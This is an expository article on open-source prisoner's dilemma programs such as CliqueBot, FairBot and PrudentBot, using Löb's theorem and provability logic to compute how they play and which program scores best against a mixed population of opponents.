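# Choosing an open-source prisoner's dilemma program against a mixed population of opponents

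## The game, the programs and the choice to be made

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose once, without seeing the other's choice, whether to cooperate (C) or defect (D). If one defects and the other cooperates, the defector gets T (the temptation) and the cooperator gets S (the sucker's payoff). Two cooperators get R each (the reward), and two defectors get P each (the punishment). The game counts as a prisoner's dilemma when T > R > P > S. The examples below use T = 3, R = 2, P = 0 and S = −1, the values used in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026).

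| Payoff to the player | Opponent cooperates | Opponent defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | R = 2 | S = −1 |
| Player defects | T = 3 | P = 0 |

Suppose first that neither player can learn anything about the other. If the opponent cooperates, defecting gives a payoff of 3 rather than 2. If the opponent defects, it gives 0 rather than −1. With these numbers, defection is worth one unit more however likely the player thinks cooperation is, so D strictly dominates C. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* entry, this argument requires only that each player know their own payoffs, not that the opponent be rational. Howard (1988), in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, adds two weaker arguments for defecting. Mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium (a pair of choices from which neither player gains by changing alone), and defection has the better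 worst case.

But two players who follow this reasoning get 0 each, when they could have had 2 each. Each time a player defects, that player gains one unit and the opponent loses three. Reputation doesn't change this, because the payoffs already include whatever a reputation is worth to the player. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) states this condition explicitly.

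### Programs that read each other

In the open-source version of the game, players submit computer programs instead of choosing actions. Each program receives the other's source code as input and outputs C or D. A(B) denotes the action that program A outputs when given B's source code. A match between A and B produces the actions A(B) and B(A), and the players collect their payoffs from the table above. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) defines the outcome this way and calls the study of such matches open-source game theory.

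Howard pictured the set-up as a tournament of masked players who cannot recognise each other as individuals but can see how each other's minds work. He took the idea from the game theorist Ken Binmore, who had suggested studying players with their Gödel numbers (numbers that encode a program's whole text) written on their foreheads.

Every program has to return an answer, and researchers ensure this in different ways. Howard sets a time limit. *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) uses a small programming language without loops, in which every program stops. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) allows a program that never halts to count as having made some default move, such as defecting.

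The dominance argument for defection compares two actions while holding the opponent's action fixed. A player who submits a program is choosing a text, and the opponent's action can depend on that text. Someone who swaps a cooperating program for a defecting one may hope to move from R to T but instead land on P, because the opponent has read the new program and responded to it. A player would still gain one unit if their program's output could change from C to D while the opponent's output stayed the same, but they cannot change the output without changing the text that the opponent reads.

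The two simplest programs ignore the code they receive as input. CooperateBot always outputs C and DefectBot always outputs D. In a match between them, CooperateBot's player gets −1 and DefectBot's player gets 3. If these were the only programs available, choosing a program would be the same as choosing an action in the original game.

### Cooperating only with copies

Howard asks how to write a good program for his tournament. He first considers simulating the opponent and picking the best response, but two programs that do this would simulate each other forever. He then considers the argument that simulation is pointless anyway, because D is best whatever the opponent does. Finally, he describes a program that does better than always defecting. It cooperates if the opponent's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. Against DefectBot it gets 0, the same as another DefectBot would,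 but against its own copy it gets 2.

Howard called the program MIRROR. As his paper was going to press, he found that R. Preston McAfee had reached the same result in an unpublished 1984 article. Tennenholtz reached it again in 2004. The program has had several names since, and the name that lasted, CliqueBot, comes from *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014).

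```
CooperateBot(opponent):  return C
DefectBot(opponent):     return D
CliqueBot(opponent):     if opponent = CliqueBot's own source code, return C
                         otherwise return D
```

CliqueBot has to recognise its own text, but it cannot store that entire text inside itself, because it would then have to be longer than itself. Howard's solution is to write the program in two parts, a set of instructions followed by a copy of those instructions in quotation marks. The instructions check that the opponent's text begins with the quoted passage and continues with the same passage inside quotation marks. The program can therefore check for its whole text while storing only half of it. Programmers call a text that reproduces itself in this way a quine, and Howard printed a working self-recogniser in 37 lines of BASIC.

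CliqueBot cooperates only with programs whose text matches its own, so it defects against programs that behave identically but are written differently. Adding a few spaces to one line of Howard's program, and changing the stored copy to match, produces a program that behaves the same way, yet the two defect against each other. Critch gets the same effect by adding a comment to the code, or by writing one program in C++ and the other in Python. Barasz and colleagues expect a population of such programs to resemble an "all-out war between incompatible cliques". Two players who both want to cooperate would have to agree on one exact text in advance. LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues object in *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem* that this requires prior coordination beyond the exchange of code.

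One patch is to give the program a list of approved texts and have it cooperate with any opponent whose text is on the list. Its author then has to foresee every worthwhile partner and make sure that each would cooperate back. Howard suggests comparing only the subroutine that each program uses for the prisoner's dilemma, so that the rest of the code can differ. This makes the clique larger, but it still excludes programs whose subroutine does the same thing in different code.

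The weakness is worst in a varied population. Suppose the possible opponents are CooperateBots, DefectBots and FairBots, where a FairBot cooperates if and only if it finds a proof that its opponent cooperates with it. None of these is a copy of CliqueBot, so CliqueBot defects against all of them. The FairBots find no proof that CliqueBot cooperates, so they defect too, as Oesterheld notes. CliqueBot therefore behaves exactly like DefectBot in this population. It gets 3 against each CooperateBot but misses the 2 it could have had with each FairBot.

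### Program equilibrium and unexploitability

Tennenholtz introduced the standard notion of stability for these games, called program equilibrium. It is a Nash equilibrium of the game of choosing programs, meaning a pair of submitted programs such that neither player gains by switching to a different one while the other's stays the same. Two CliqueBots form a program equilibrium because each player gets 2, and a player who submits any other text meets a defection and can get at most 0. Two DefectBots also form one, since nobody can get more than 0 against a DefectBot. Two CooperateBots do not, because either player could switch to DefectBot and get 3.

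There are many program equilibria. Tennenholtz proved that programs can sustain any outcome of the game, including randomised play, in which each player expects at least the payoff they could secure if the other player tried to minimise it. In the prisoner's dilemma that payoff is P, here 0. So there is a program equilibrium in which one player cooperates for certain while the other defects with probability one half, for expected payoffs of 0.5 and 2.5. The programs enforce this by defecting against anyone who departs from it. A player who knows only that a program belongs to some equilibrium therefore knows rather little about whether to submit it.

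Barasz and colleagues call a program X unexploitable if there is no program Y such that X cooperates with Y while Y defects against X. CliqueBot is unexploitable because it cooperates only with its exact copy, which also cooperates. DefectBot is unexploitable because it never cooperates. CooperateBot is exploitable, since it cooperates with DefectBot, which defects against it. The owner of an unexploitable program never receives S, so the worst possible result with the standard numbers is 0.

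An unexploitable program can still exploit others by defecting while they cooperate. DefectBot, for example, is unexploitable but exploits every CooperateBot it plays.

If a program is unexploitable and cooperates with its own copy, two copies of it form a program equilibrium. Each player gets R, and a player who switched programs could do better only by getting T, which requires defecting while the original program cooperates. An unexploitable program rules that out. Duclaux and colleagues use this argument for a version of FairBot that limits the length of the proofs it looks for. The argument doesn't depend on comparing program texts, so cooperation in equilibrium doesn't need CliqueBot's fragile test, provided some sturdier program has both properties.

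### One submission, many possible opponents

An equilibrium describes two programs that are good replies to each other, but a player about to meet a stranger has no particular program to reply to. Critch and colleagues make a related case for studying open-source games whether or not the programs' designers are in equilibrium. Designers often cannot foresee the outcome of even a single match, they argue, so it makes little sense to model them as having settled into an equilibrium.

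No program is best against every opponent. One opponent might cooperate only with the exact text of DefectBot, and another only with DefectBot plus one added comment. Each yields 3 to the text it favours and at most 0 to any other, and no program can be both texts. Howard had already observed that how good a program is depends on the programs around it, and that there may be no best one for all populations. Anyone asking which program to submit therefore has to specify the population.

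Let the opponents be CooperateBots, DefectBots and FairBots, in shares c, d and f that add up to 1. The player knows the shares and submits one program, X. Only then does chance draw an opponent, each type coming up with probability equal to its share. X and the opponent read each other's code, each outputs an action, and the game is over. Writing u(X, Y) for the payoff to X's player in a match with Y, the player wants the X that makes this sum as large as possible:

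c · u(X, CooperateBot) + d · u(X, DefectBot) + f · u(X, FairBot)

The opponents' code stays the same whatever X is, although a FairBot's action depends on X's code. The candidates for X include the programs already described and PrudentBot, which runs FairBot's test and also checks how the opponent treats DefectBot.

Choosing a program for a mixed population differs from finding the best reply to one known opponent, because the best replies to different opponents can conflict. Against a CooperateBot, a player would submit DefectBot and get 3. Against a DefectBot, any program that defects gets 0, and nothing does better. Against a FairBot, even CooperateBot is a best reply, since it gets 2 and FairBot's unexploitability rules out getting 3. DefectBot is therefore ideal against CooperateBot but poor against FairBot.

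But the submitted program doesn't have to be a compromise between them, because it reads the opponent's code before it acts and can choose a different action for each opponent. If every type came in a single known text, a lookup table that cooperates with the exact text of FairBot and defects against everything else would be enough. A FairBot could easily prove that such a program cooperates with it, and would cooperate back. But the same type can be written in endlessly many ways, and a lookup table can't recognize unfamiliar versions, which is also why CliqueBot fails. A dependable program therefore has to work out from unfamiliar code how the opponent will behave.

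It is also a different problem from choosing a bare action. A player whose program cannot read the opponent's source code can choose only CooperateBot, DefectBot or a coin toss between them. If the opponents cannot read source code either, then, as Duclaux and colleagues show, choosing a program amounts to choosing an action in the original game, and defection dominates. Defection no longer dominates if the opponents can read, because a FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot and defects against DefectBot. The better choice then depends on how large f is.

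## How proof-based programs decide whether to cooperate

FairBot handles unfamiliar code better than CliqueBot because it looks for a proof of what the opponent will do. The opponent's code can be written in any way, as long as such a proof exists.

```
FairBot(opponent):   if PA proves "opponent(FairBot) = C", return C
                     otherwise return D
```

PA is Peano Arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers. It can express statements about programs because one can encode a program's text as a number and a run of the program as a calculation. "This program outputs C when given that text" then becomes a statement of arithmetic, which PA may or may not prove. FairBot's rule refers to FairBot itself, so the program needs its own text, which it gets with the same quoting trick that CliqueBot uses.

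The rule sets no limit on the length of the proof. LaVictoire and colleagues make this simplification openly, giving their programs an oracle that reports whether a statement has any proof. A program that actually runs must stop searching at some maximum proof length, and Barasz and colleagues say their results also hold for such programs, given the right limits.

FairBot is unexploitable if PA proves only true statements. Whenever FairBot cooperates, PA has proved that the opponent cooperates, so the opponent does.

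FairBot defects against DefectBot. PA proves that DefectBot outputs D, so if PA is consistent, it can't also prove that DefectBot outputs C. FairBot's search for that proof therefore fails, and both players get 0.

FairBot can prove in a couple of lines that CooperateBot will cooperate with it, because CooperateBot's code returns C on every input. FairBot therefore cooperates, and its player gets 2 when defecting would have brought 3. FairBot checks only whether the opponent cooperates, not whether it would still cooperate if FairBot defected, so it treats CooperateBot just like an opponent that would have answered a defection with a defection. Barasz and colleagues regard this as FairBot's main fault.

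Two FairBots cooperate with each other, but this is harder to show. Each cooperates only if there is a proof that the other cooperates. Mutual cooperation looks consistent with this rule, but so does mutual defection, where neither program finds a proof. Vladimir Slepnev's proof that they cooperate uses a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955.

### Löb's theorem

The theorem concerns what PA can prove about its own proofs. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, distinguishes two claims that are easy to confuse. The first, "PA proves X", is a statement we make about PA from outside. The second is a sentence of arithmetic, written □X, which means that some number encodes a PA proof of X. Arithmetic can express this because a proof is a text, and a number can encode a text. PA can use □X in its own proofs, like any other sentence about numbers.

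Anyone who trusts PA believes □X → X for every X: if PA proves X, then X is true. One might expect PA to prove all these sentences as well. Löb's theorem is that it proves them only in the cases where they are no help:

> If PA proves □X → X, then PA proves X.

The online explainer *Intuitive cooperation* illustrates Löb's theorem with a watch seller who announces that if he tells you his watches are genuine, then they are genuine. An ordinary seller could say this whether or not the watches were genuine. A seller who obeyed Löb's theorem could say it only if he also told you outright that they were genuine.

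Löb's theorem follows from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, by which no consistent system containing PA can prove its own consistency. Suppose PA proves □X → X, and consider the system formed by adding "X is false" to PA as an axiom. This enlarged system proves that X is false, so it proves that PA has no proof of X. But PA has no proof of X exactly when adding "X is false" to PA produces no contradiction. The enlarged system therefore proves its own consistency, so by Gödel's theorem it is inconsistent. This means that "X is false" contradicts PA, so PA proves X.

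The derivation also runs the other way. As Levine notes, Gödel's theorem is the special case of Löb's in which X is a contradiction.

### Why two FairBots cooperate

If the two FairBots have exactly the same text, the proof that they cooperate is short. Let X be "FairBot cooperates with FairBot". FairBot's code guarantees that if PA proves X, then FairBot cooperates, so PA proves □X → X. By Löb's theorem, PA proves X.

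Barasz and colleagues prefer a longer version that doesn't rely on the two texts being the same. Suppose different programmers write two FairBots, FairBot₁ and FairBot₂. Let p be the statement that FairBot₁ cooperates with FairBot₂, and q the statement that FairBot₂ cooperates with FairBot₁.

1. PA proves □p → q and □q → p. These come straight from the code. FairBot₂ cooperates if there is a proof that FairBot₁ cooperates with it, and FairBot₁ does the same with the roles exchanged.
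2. PA proves (□p and □q) → (p and q). This only joins the two parts of line 1.
3. PA proves □(p and q) → (□p and □q). Anyone with a proof of "p and q" can get a proof of p, and a proof of q, by adding one step.
4. PA proves □(p and q) → (p and q). This chains line 3 to line 2.
5. PA proves p and q. Line 4 has the form □X → X, where X is "p and q", so Löb's theorem applies.

After line 5, FairBot₁ can find a proof of q and FairBot₂ can find a proof of p, so both output C and each player gets 2. Neither program has to wait for the other to finish its search, because the proofs depend only on the two programs' source code.

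No matching argument leads to mutual defection. FairBot cooperates if there is a proof that its opponent cooperates and defects otherwise, so proving that FairBot defects requires proving that no such proof exists. PA can't prove that even one statement is unprovable, because an inconsistent PA would prove every statement, and so PA would be proving its own consistency. Barasz and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to the programs acting when they find a proof of cooperation, with no corresponding proof that triggers defection.

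Only line 1 mentions the programs, and it relies just on the rule each follows, so adding comments, changing the programming language or encoding texts as numbers differently makes no difference. The two FairBots can also use different axioms, as long as both systems prove everything PA proves. For example, a FairBot that searches for proofs in PA plus the axiom "PA is inconsistent" still cooperates with one that uses PA plus "PA is consistent", even though these axioms contradict each other. The first FairBot loses its guarantee against exploitation, however, because its added axiom is false. Duclaux and colleagues have used Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof, to formalize the theory for programs with limited searches.

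### PrudentBot's two tests

Barasz and colleagues designed PrudentBot to keep FairBot's cooperation with other FairBots while defecting against CooperateBot.

```
PrudentBot(opponent):   if PA proves "opponent(PrudentBot) = C"
                        and PA+1 proves "opponent(DefectBot) = D", return C
                        otherwise return D
```

PA+1 is PA with one extra axiom, that PA is consistent. The cooperation test, in PA, is the same as FairBot's and makes PrudentBot unexploitable for the same reason. The DefectBot test, in PA+1, is a third-party test, which means it checks how the opponent would treat a program that isn't in the match. An opponent that cooperates even with DefectBot will probably cooperate with anything, so PrudentBot doesn't need to cooperate in return.

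| Opponent | Cooperation test | DefectBot test | PrudentBot's action |
|---|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | passes | fails | D |
| DefectBot | fails | passes | D |
| FairBot | passes | passes | C |
| PrudentBot | passes | passes | C |

CooperateBot passes PrudentBot's cooperation test because PA can prove from its code that it always outputs C. It fails the DefectBot test because it also cooperates with DefectBot, so PA+1 cannot prove that it defects there. PrudentBot therefore defects against CooperateBot, and PrudentBot's player gets 3.

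PA+1 proves that DefectBot defects against another DefectBot, but there is no proof that DefectBot cooperates with PrudentBot. PrudentBot therefore defects too, and both players get 0.

FairBot passes the DefectBot test because PA+1 proves that FairBot defects against DefectBot. FairBot would cooperate with DefectBot only if PA proved that DefectBot cooperates. PA proves that DefectBot defects, so a proof that it cooperates would make PA inconsistent. PA+1 rules out such a proof because it adds the axiom that PA is consistent.

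The cooperation test then passes, as it did between two FairBots. PA can prove that the proof just described is valid in PA+1, because checking a given proof is a finite calculation. Within PA, PrudentBot's rule for this match therefore reduces to "cooperate if and only if PA proves that FairBot cooperates", which is the same as FairBot's rule. Line 1 of the earlier proof holds for this pair, the other four lines follow, and both programs cooperate.

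Two PrudentBots reach cooperation in the same way. PrudentBot would cooperate with DefectBot only if PA proved that DefectBot cooperates, which again would make PA inconsistent. PA+1 therefore proves that PrudentBot defects against DefectBot. Because both programs pass the DefectBot test, each one's rule reduces to FairBot's, and Löb's theorem implies that they cooperate.

### Why the DefectBot test needs PA+1

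Suppose PrudentBot used PA for both tests. To cooperate with FairBot, it would need a PA proof that FairBot defects against DefectBot. FairBot defects there because it finds no proof of the false statement "DefectBot(FairBot) = C", so PA would have to prove that PA contains no proof of that statement. Since an inconsistent system proves every statement, PA would then be proving its own consistency, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out. PrudentBot would therefore defect against FairBot.

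A PrudentBot built this way would defect against FairBot and against copies of itself, because PA cannot prove that either program defects against DefectBot. It would still be unexploitable, but it would behave like DefectBot against these four opponents.

Using PA+1 for both tests doesn't fix the program. It could then cooperate with a FairBot that searches in PA, but its defection against DefectBot would depend on a failed search in PA+1. PA+1 cannot prove that its own searches fail, so two copies of the program would defect against each other. The system for the DefectBot test has to be stronger than the system for the cooperation test, and one extra consistency axiom is enough.

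### Calculating the outcome of a match

We can work out how these programs play without searching for proofs, because all four are what Barasz and colleagues call modal agents. A modal agent's action depends only on which statements are provable about how the opponent acts against it and against certain simpler programs. Barasz and colleagues prove that a modal agent treats two opponents alike whenever PA proves that the two behave alike towards everyone. CliqueBot is not a modal agent, because it can defect against a reworded copy of itself.

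For modal agents, each match reduces to a formula in Gödel–Löb provability logic. *A primer on provability logic* describes this as ordinary propositional logic with one added symbol, □, read as "provable". A wiki article, *modal combat*, notes that the logic is decidable, meaning that a mechanical procedure can determine whether any given formula is provable. Two of the paper's authors wrote a program that does this and used it to check their results.

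A version of the calculation is short enough to do by hand. It goes in numbered rounds, starting at 0:

- In round 0, count every statement of the form "PA proves X" as true.
- In each later round, count "PA proves X" as true if X came out true in every earlier round.
- Treat "PA+1 proves X" the same way, but ignore what happened to X in round 0. Round 0 represents the case in which PA is inconsistent and so proves everything, and the extra axiom of PA+1 excludes that case.

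In the real match, a program plays the action it settles on. The rounds are a way of calculating that action and don't correspond to stages of play.

| Program and opponent | Round 0 | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 and later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairBot against DefectBot | C | D | D | D |
| FairBot against FairBot | C | C | C | C |
| PrudentBot against DefectBot | C | D | D | D |
| PrudentBot against CooperateBot | C | C | D | D |
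| PrudentBot against FairBot | C | C | C | C |
| PrudentBot against PrudentBot | C | C | C | C |
| PrudentBot with PA in both tests, against FairBot | C | D | D | D |

The top and bottom lines together show the reason for PA+1. FairBot plays C against DefectBot in round 0 and D in every later round. A test in PA includes round 0, so the statement "FairBot defects against DefectBot" fails the test from round 1 on. The statement passes a test in PA+1 because that test starts at round 1.

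Here are the results of all the matches. Each cell gives the row program's action, then the column program's action, then the payoff to the row program's player.

| | CooperateBot | DefectBot | FairBot | PrudentBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CooperateBot** | C, C: 2 | C, D: −1 | C, C: 2 | C, D: −1 |
| **DefectBot** | D, C: 3 | D, D: 0 | D, D: 0 | D, D: 0 |
| **FairBot** | C, C: 2 | D, D: 0 | C, C: 2 | C, C: 2 |
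| **PrudentBot** | D, C: 3 | D, D: 0 | C, C: 2 | C, C: 2 |

PrudentBot's row is the same as FairBot's except in the first column, where PrudentBot does one unit better. *modal combat* makes the stronger claim that PrudentBot dominates FairBot. This is true for these four opponents but not in general, and a counterexample is easy to find.

A FairBot can search for its proofs in PA+1 instead of PA. An ordinary FairBot cooperates with this variant, since a difference in axioms doesn't matter between FairBots. PrudentBot defects against it because PrudentBot needs a proof in PA+1 that the variant defects against DefectBot. Such a proof would have to show that the variant's search in PA+1 fails, which would require PA+1 to prove its own consistency, and it can't. The variant defects too, so PrudentBot's player gets 0 where FairBot's would have got 2. A commenter in the online discussion *Is there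 only one FairBot?* gives this example and a similar one, a program that cooperates if PA proves that PA proves that the opponent cooperates. Both programs are unexploitable and cooperate with their own copies.

PrudentBot can deal with these two if it runs its DefectBot test in PA+2, which adds the axiom that PA+1 is consistent. Barasz and colleagues recommend using PA+n for some large n, because this lets the program cooperate with more opponents without making it less safe. But no n is high enough for every potential partner. They describe a family of slower FairBots, one for each number K, that cooperate only if PA+K is consistent and proves that the opponent cooperates. They state, without giving a proof, that any modal agent that defects against DefectBot fails to reach mutual cooperation with the members of this family once K is large enough. If a population includes "FairBots", it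 therefore matters which proof system they use. The matches in the table assume PA.

### What a program can do without a third-party test

The DefectBot test looks like an awkward addition because it involves a program that isn't in the match. One might hope to replace it with a cleverer question about the match itself.

A program that cooperates if and only if PA proves that the two players will act alike follows the same rule as FairBot in effect: it cooperates exactly when PA proves that its opponent cooperates. If PA proves that the opponent cooperates, then "the players act alike" is provably equivalent to "the program cooperates", and Löb's theorem implies that the program cooperates. Conversely, if the program cooperates, PA has proved that the players act alike and can also prove that the program cooperates, so it can prove that the opponent does too. The program therefore cooperates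 even with CooperateBot, which cooperates regardless of what its opponent does.

A commenter on *Is there only one FairBot?* examined the rules that refer only to the current match and do not nest one provability claim inside another. Up to logical equivalence, four of these rules are unexploitable, and of those four, only FairBot cooperates with a copy of itself.

Theorem 4.10 of Barasz and colleagues shows that the obstacle applies to all modal agents of rank 0, meaning those with no third-party test. If PA proves that such an agent cooperates with FairBot, then PA also proves that it cooperates with CooperateBot.

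The action of a modal agent X of rank 0 depends only on what is provable about one statement, that the opponent cooperates with X. So there is a formula φ, built from provability claims, such that X cooperates exactly when φ holds of that statement.

Against CooperateBot, the statement is true and PA knows it, so X cooperates with CooperateBot exactly when φ(true) holds.

Against FairBot, the statement is "FairBot cooperates with X". By FairBot's rule, this is equivalent to "PA proves that X cooperates with FairBot".

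Now suppose that PA does prove that X cooperates with FairBot. PA can check that proof, so it also proves that the proof exists, and therefore that FairBot cooperates with X. The only statement fed into φ is then provably true, as it was with CooperateBot, so X must act the same way against both opponents. Since PA proves that X cooperates with FairBot, it also proves that X cooperates with CooperateBot.

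Once FairBot provably cooperates with X, PA can't prove anything about FairBot's action in that match that distinguishes it from CooperateBot. The two programs differ only in how they would act against other opponents. CooperateBot cooperates with DefectBot and FairBot doesn't, and PrudentBot's third-party test detects this difference.

The theorem also limits payoffs. FairBot cooperates with X only if PA proves that X cooperates with FairBot. So a rank-0 modal agent can get either 2 from both FairBots and CooperateBots, or 3 from CooperateBots and at most 0 from FairBots. PrudentBot gets 3 from CooperateBots and 2 from FairBots.

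The theorem applies only to modal agents. It doesn't cover the lookup table described earlier, which recognises a FairBot by its exact text.

### The two-system design and SharkBot

A later design tries to exploit CooperateBot without a third party by using two proof systems of different strength.

```
TwoSystemBot(opponent):   if the weak system proves "opponent(TwoSystemBot) = C", return D
                          otherwise, if the strong system proves it, return C
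                          otherwise return D
```

The designer objected that PrudentBot's DefectBot test depends on an imaginary match. An opponent that detects it has been matched with DefectBot instead of its real opponent might behave oddly, so the test would be a poor guide to what it does in the real match. The two-system program uses only proofs about the real match. The idea is that if even a weak system can prove that the opponent cooperates, the cooperation probably doesn't depend on much.

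If the weak system is PA and the strong one is PA+1, PA proves that CooperateBot cooperates, so the program defects and gets a payoff of 3. Neither system proves that DefectBot cooperates, so the program defects against it too. The program is unexploitable because it cooperates only after the strong system has proved that the opponent cooperates.

Two copies cooperate with each other. PA could prove that one copy cooperates only if it could prove that this copy's weak search fails, and PA cannot prove that any search in PA fails. Both weak searches therefore fail. PA+1 can prove that they fail, so each copy is left with the rule "cooperate if PA+1 proves that the other cooperates". This is FairBot's rule with PA+1 in place of PA, and Löb's theorem also holds for PA+1.

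The two-system program has difficulty cooperating with FairBots. A FairBot cooperates only if it finds a proof that the two-system program cooperates, which requires proving that the program's weak search fails. The FairBot's proof system must therefore prove that the weak system is consistent. When the weak system is PA, an ordinary FairBot, which also searches in PA, cannot prove this, so the two programs defect against each other.

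A FairBot that searches in PA+1 meets the condition, but that isn't sufficient for cooperation. If this FairBot cooperated, it would have found a proof, which is a finite text that PA can check line by line. PA would then prove that the FairBot cooperates, the two-system program's weak search would succeed, and the program would defect. But a FairBot with a sound proof system never cooperates with a defector. So this FairBot can't cooperate, and both programs defect here too. The same reasoning covers every FairBot with a sound system and an unlimited search. Replacing PA with a much weaker system doesn't change this if the weaker system can still verify finite calculations.

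This is to be expected from Theorem 4.10. "PA+1 proves X" means the same as "PA proves that if PA is consistent, then X", so the two-system program is a modal agent of rank 0. Because it exploits CooperateBot, it cannot achieve cooperation with FairBot. In a population of CooperateBots, DefectBots and FairBots, it scores the same as DefectBot. It does better than DefectBot only when some opponents resemble it.

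Limits on proof length may change this. The designer suggested that both searches could use the same axioms, with a short maximum proof length for the weak search and a much longer one for the strong search. The weak search's limit might then be too short to verify the proof that a FairBot has found. A FairBot with a long enough search could prove that the weak search fails by checking every short proof, so the two programs might cooperate. This doesn't conflict with Theorem 4.10, because the theorem's proof assumes that PA can always check any existing proof, however long.

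SharkBot is another proposal that doesn't use DefectBot. It adds a second condition to a variant of FairBot's rule, intended to identify opponents that cooperate even when they can prove that SharkBot will defect. Its proposer expected it to cooperate with FairBot and with copies of itself, and to exploit CooperateBot. Theorem 4.10 rules out that combination if the rule refers only to what PA can prove about the two players' actions in the current match. Including statements about SharkBot's own action doesn't avoid this result, because Barasz and colleagues prove that any rule containing such statements is equivalent to one without them.

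## Expected scores against cooperators, defectors and conditional cooperators

A program's expected score is the sum of its payoffs from the table of matches, weighted by each type of opponent's share of the population. PrudentBot, for example, gets T from CooperateBots, P from DefectBots and R from FairBots, so its expected score is cT + dP + fR.

| Submitted program | Expected score | With T = 3, R = 2, P = 0, S = −1 |
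|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | cR + dS + fR | 2c − d + 2f |
| DefectBot | cT + dP + fP | 3c |
| FairBot | cR + dP + fR | 2c + 2f |
| PrudentBot | cT + dP + fR | 3c + 2f |

The first three rows also hold for programs that can actually run. Duclaux and colleagues used Lean to check how CooperateBot, DefectBot and a limited FairBot play one another. With a large enough proof budget, the programs take the same actions as those on which this table is based.

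### Where PrudentBot's lead comes from

PrudentBot's expected score is c(T − R) higher than FairBot's, because the two programs score differently only against CooperateBots. It is f(R − P) higher than DefectBot's, because those two programs score differently only against FairBots. Since T > R > P, PrudentBot does at least as well as FairBot and DefectBot against any mix of these three types. It ties with FairBot when there are no CooperateBots, and with DefectBot when there are no FairBots. Its lead over CooperateBot is c(T − R) + d(P − S), which is positive unless every opponent is a FairBot.

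No program can score more than PrudentBot in this population. PrudentBot gets the highest possible payoff from each type of opponent: T from a CooperateBot, P from a DefectBot and, because FairBot is unexploitable, R from a FairBot. Oesterheld notes that R is also the limit against a PrudentBot, so PrudentBot would still be a best choice if the population included PrudentBots. A lookup table that recognised the text of every FairBot could match PrudentBot's score.

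This argument holds for each type of opponent separately, so a player can prefer PrudentBot without knowing c, d or f, as long as the population contains only these types. A risk-averse player has the same reason to choose it, since it never does worse than the alternatives against any of the three.

The philosopher Peter Danielson made much the same comparison in a 1992 book, using programs that could recognise each other's strategies. David Gauthier, another philosopher, had proposed a conditional cooperator, which cooperates with those who will cooperate but not with those who would exploit it. According to *Artificial Morality and Artificial Law* (Philipps, 1994), Danielson thought this policy was not fully rational because it passed up the gain from exploiting unconditional cooperators. His alternative, the reciprocal cooperator, cooperates only with players whose own cooperation is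 conditional. Philipps likens the conditional cooperator to a merchant who always sells at a fair price, and the reciprocal cooperator to one who does so only if the buyer bargains for it.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the payoffs for Danielson's working versions of the reciprocal cooperator and the conditional cooperator. The two programs do equally well against unconditional defectors, conditional cooperators and their own copies. Against unconditional cooperators, the reciprocal cooperator gets T and the conditional cooperator gets R. PrudentBot and FairBot, which were named about twenty years later, differ in the same way. Danielson's programs couldn't play every opponent because programs that run each other's code can end up in an endless loop.

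### When DefectBot beats FairBot

If PrudentBot isn't available, the choice between FairBot and DefectBot depends on the mix. Both get P from DefectBots, so d doesn't affect the comparison. DefectBot gets T − R more than FairBot from each CooperateBot and R − P less from each FairBot. It therefore has the higher expected score exactly when

c(T − R) > f(R − P).

With the standard numbers this becomes c > 2f. DefectBot gains one extra unit by exploiting a CooperateBot but loses two when a FairBot doesn't cooperate with it, so it needs more than two CooperateBots for every FairBot.

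Here are the scores for two mixes that fall on opposite sides of the threshold:

| | c = 0.5, d = 0.3, f = 0.2 | c = 0.2, d = 0.3, f = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| DefectBot | 1.5 | 0.6 |
| FairBot | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| PrudentBot | 1.9 | 1.6 |

Both populations have the same share of DefectBots. In the second, the share of CooperateBots is 30 percentage points lower and the share of FairBots is 30 points higher. FairBot gets 2 from either type, so its score stays at 1.4. DefectBot gets 3 from a CooperateBot and nothing from a FairBot, so its score drops by 0.9, from above FairBot's to below it.

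Compared with FairBot, DefectBot gains 0.5 in the first mix by exploiting CooperateBots and loses 0.4 by missing out on cooperation with FairBots. In the second mix, it gains only 0.2 and loses 1.0. If d stays at 0.3, the two programs tie when c is about 0.47 and f is about 0.23. PrudentBot scores highest in both mixes. DefectBot is second-highest in the first, 0.4 behind, and FairBot is second-highest in the second, 0.2 behind.

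A player whose program can't read source code has to choose between CooperateBot and DefectBot. The same formulas show that CooperateBot scores more when f(R − P) > c(T − R) + d(P − S). With the standard numbers, f has to be above one third. So CooperateBot can outscore DefectBot even when most opponents are CooperateBots or DefectBots.

That advantage depends on the conditional cooperators being FairBots. If half the FairBots in the second mix were replaced with PrudentBots, CooperateBot would get −1 instead of 2 from each PrudentBot, and its score would fall from 1.1 to 0.35, below DefectBot's 0.6. The other three programs' scores would stay the same, since each gets the same payoff from a PrudentBot as from a FairBot.

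The thresholds also depend on the payoffs. Philipps uses 3, 2, 1 and 0 for T, R, P and S, which makes T − R equal to R − P. DefectBot then beats FairBot whenever CooperateBots outnumber FairBots, whereas the standard payoffs require more than two CooperateBots per FairBot. Oesterheld's payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0 are the standard payoffs with one added to each, so they raise every score by one and don't change the rankings.

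### A program that knows only the odds

FairBot and PrudentBot choose an action after reading the opponent's code. UncertainBot is designed for a player who knows only the probabilities of facing each possible opponent, here a PrudentBot or a CooperateBot. Two cooperators get 5 each and two defectors get 2 each. If only one player defects, the defector gets 10 and the cooperator gets 0.

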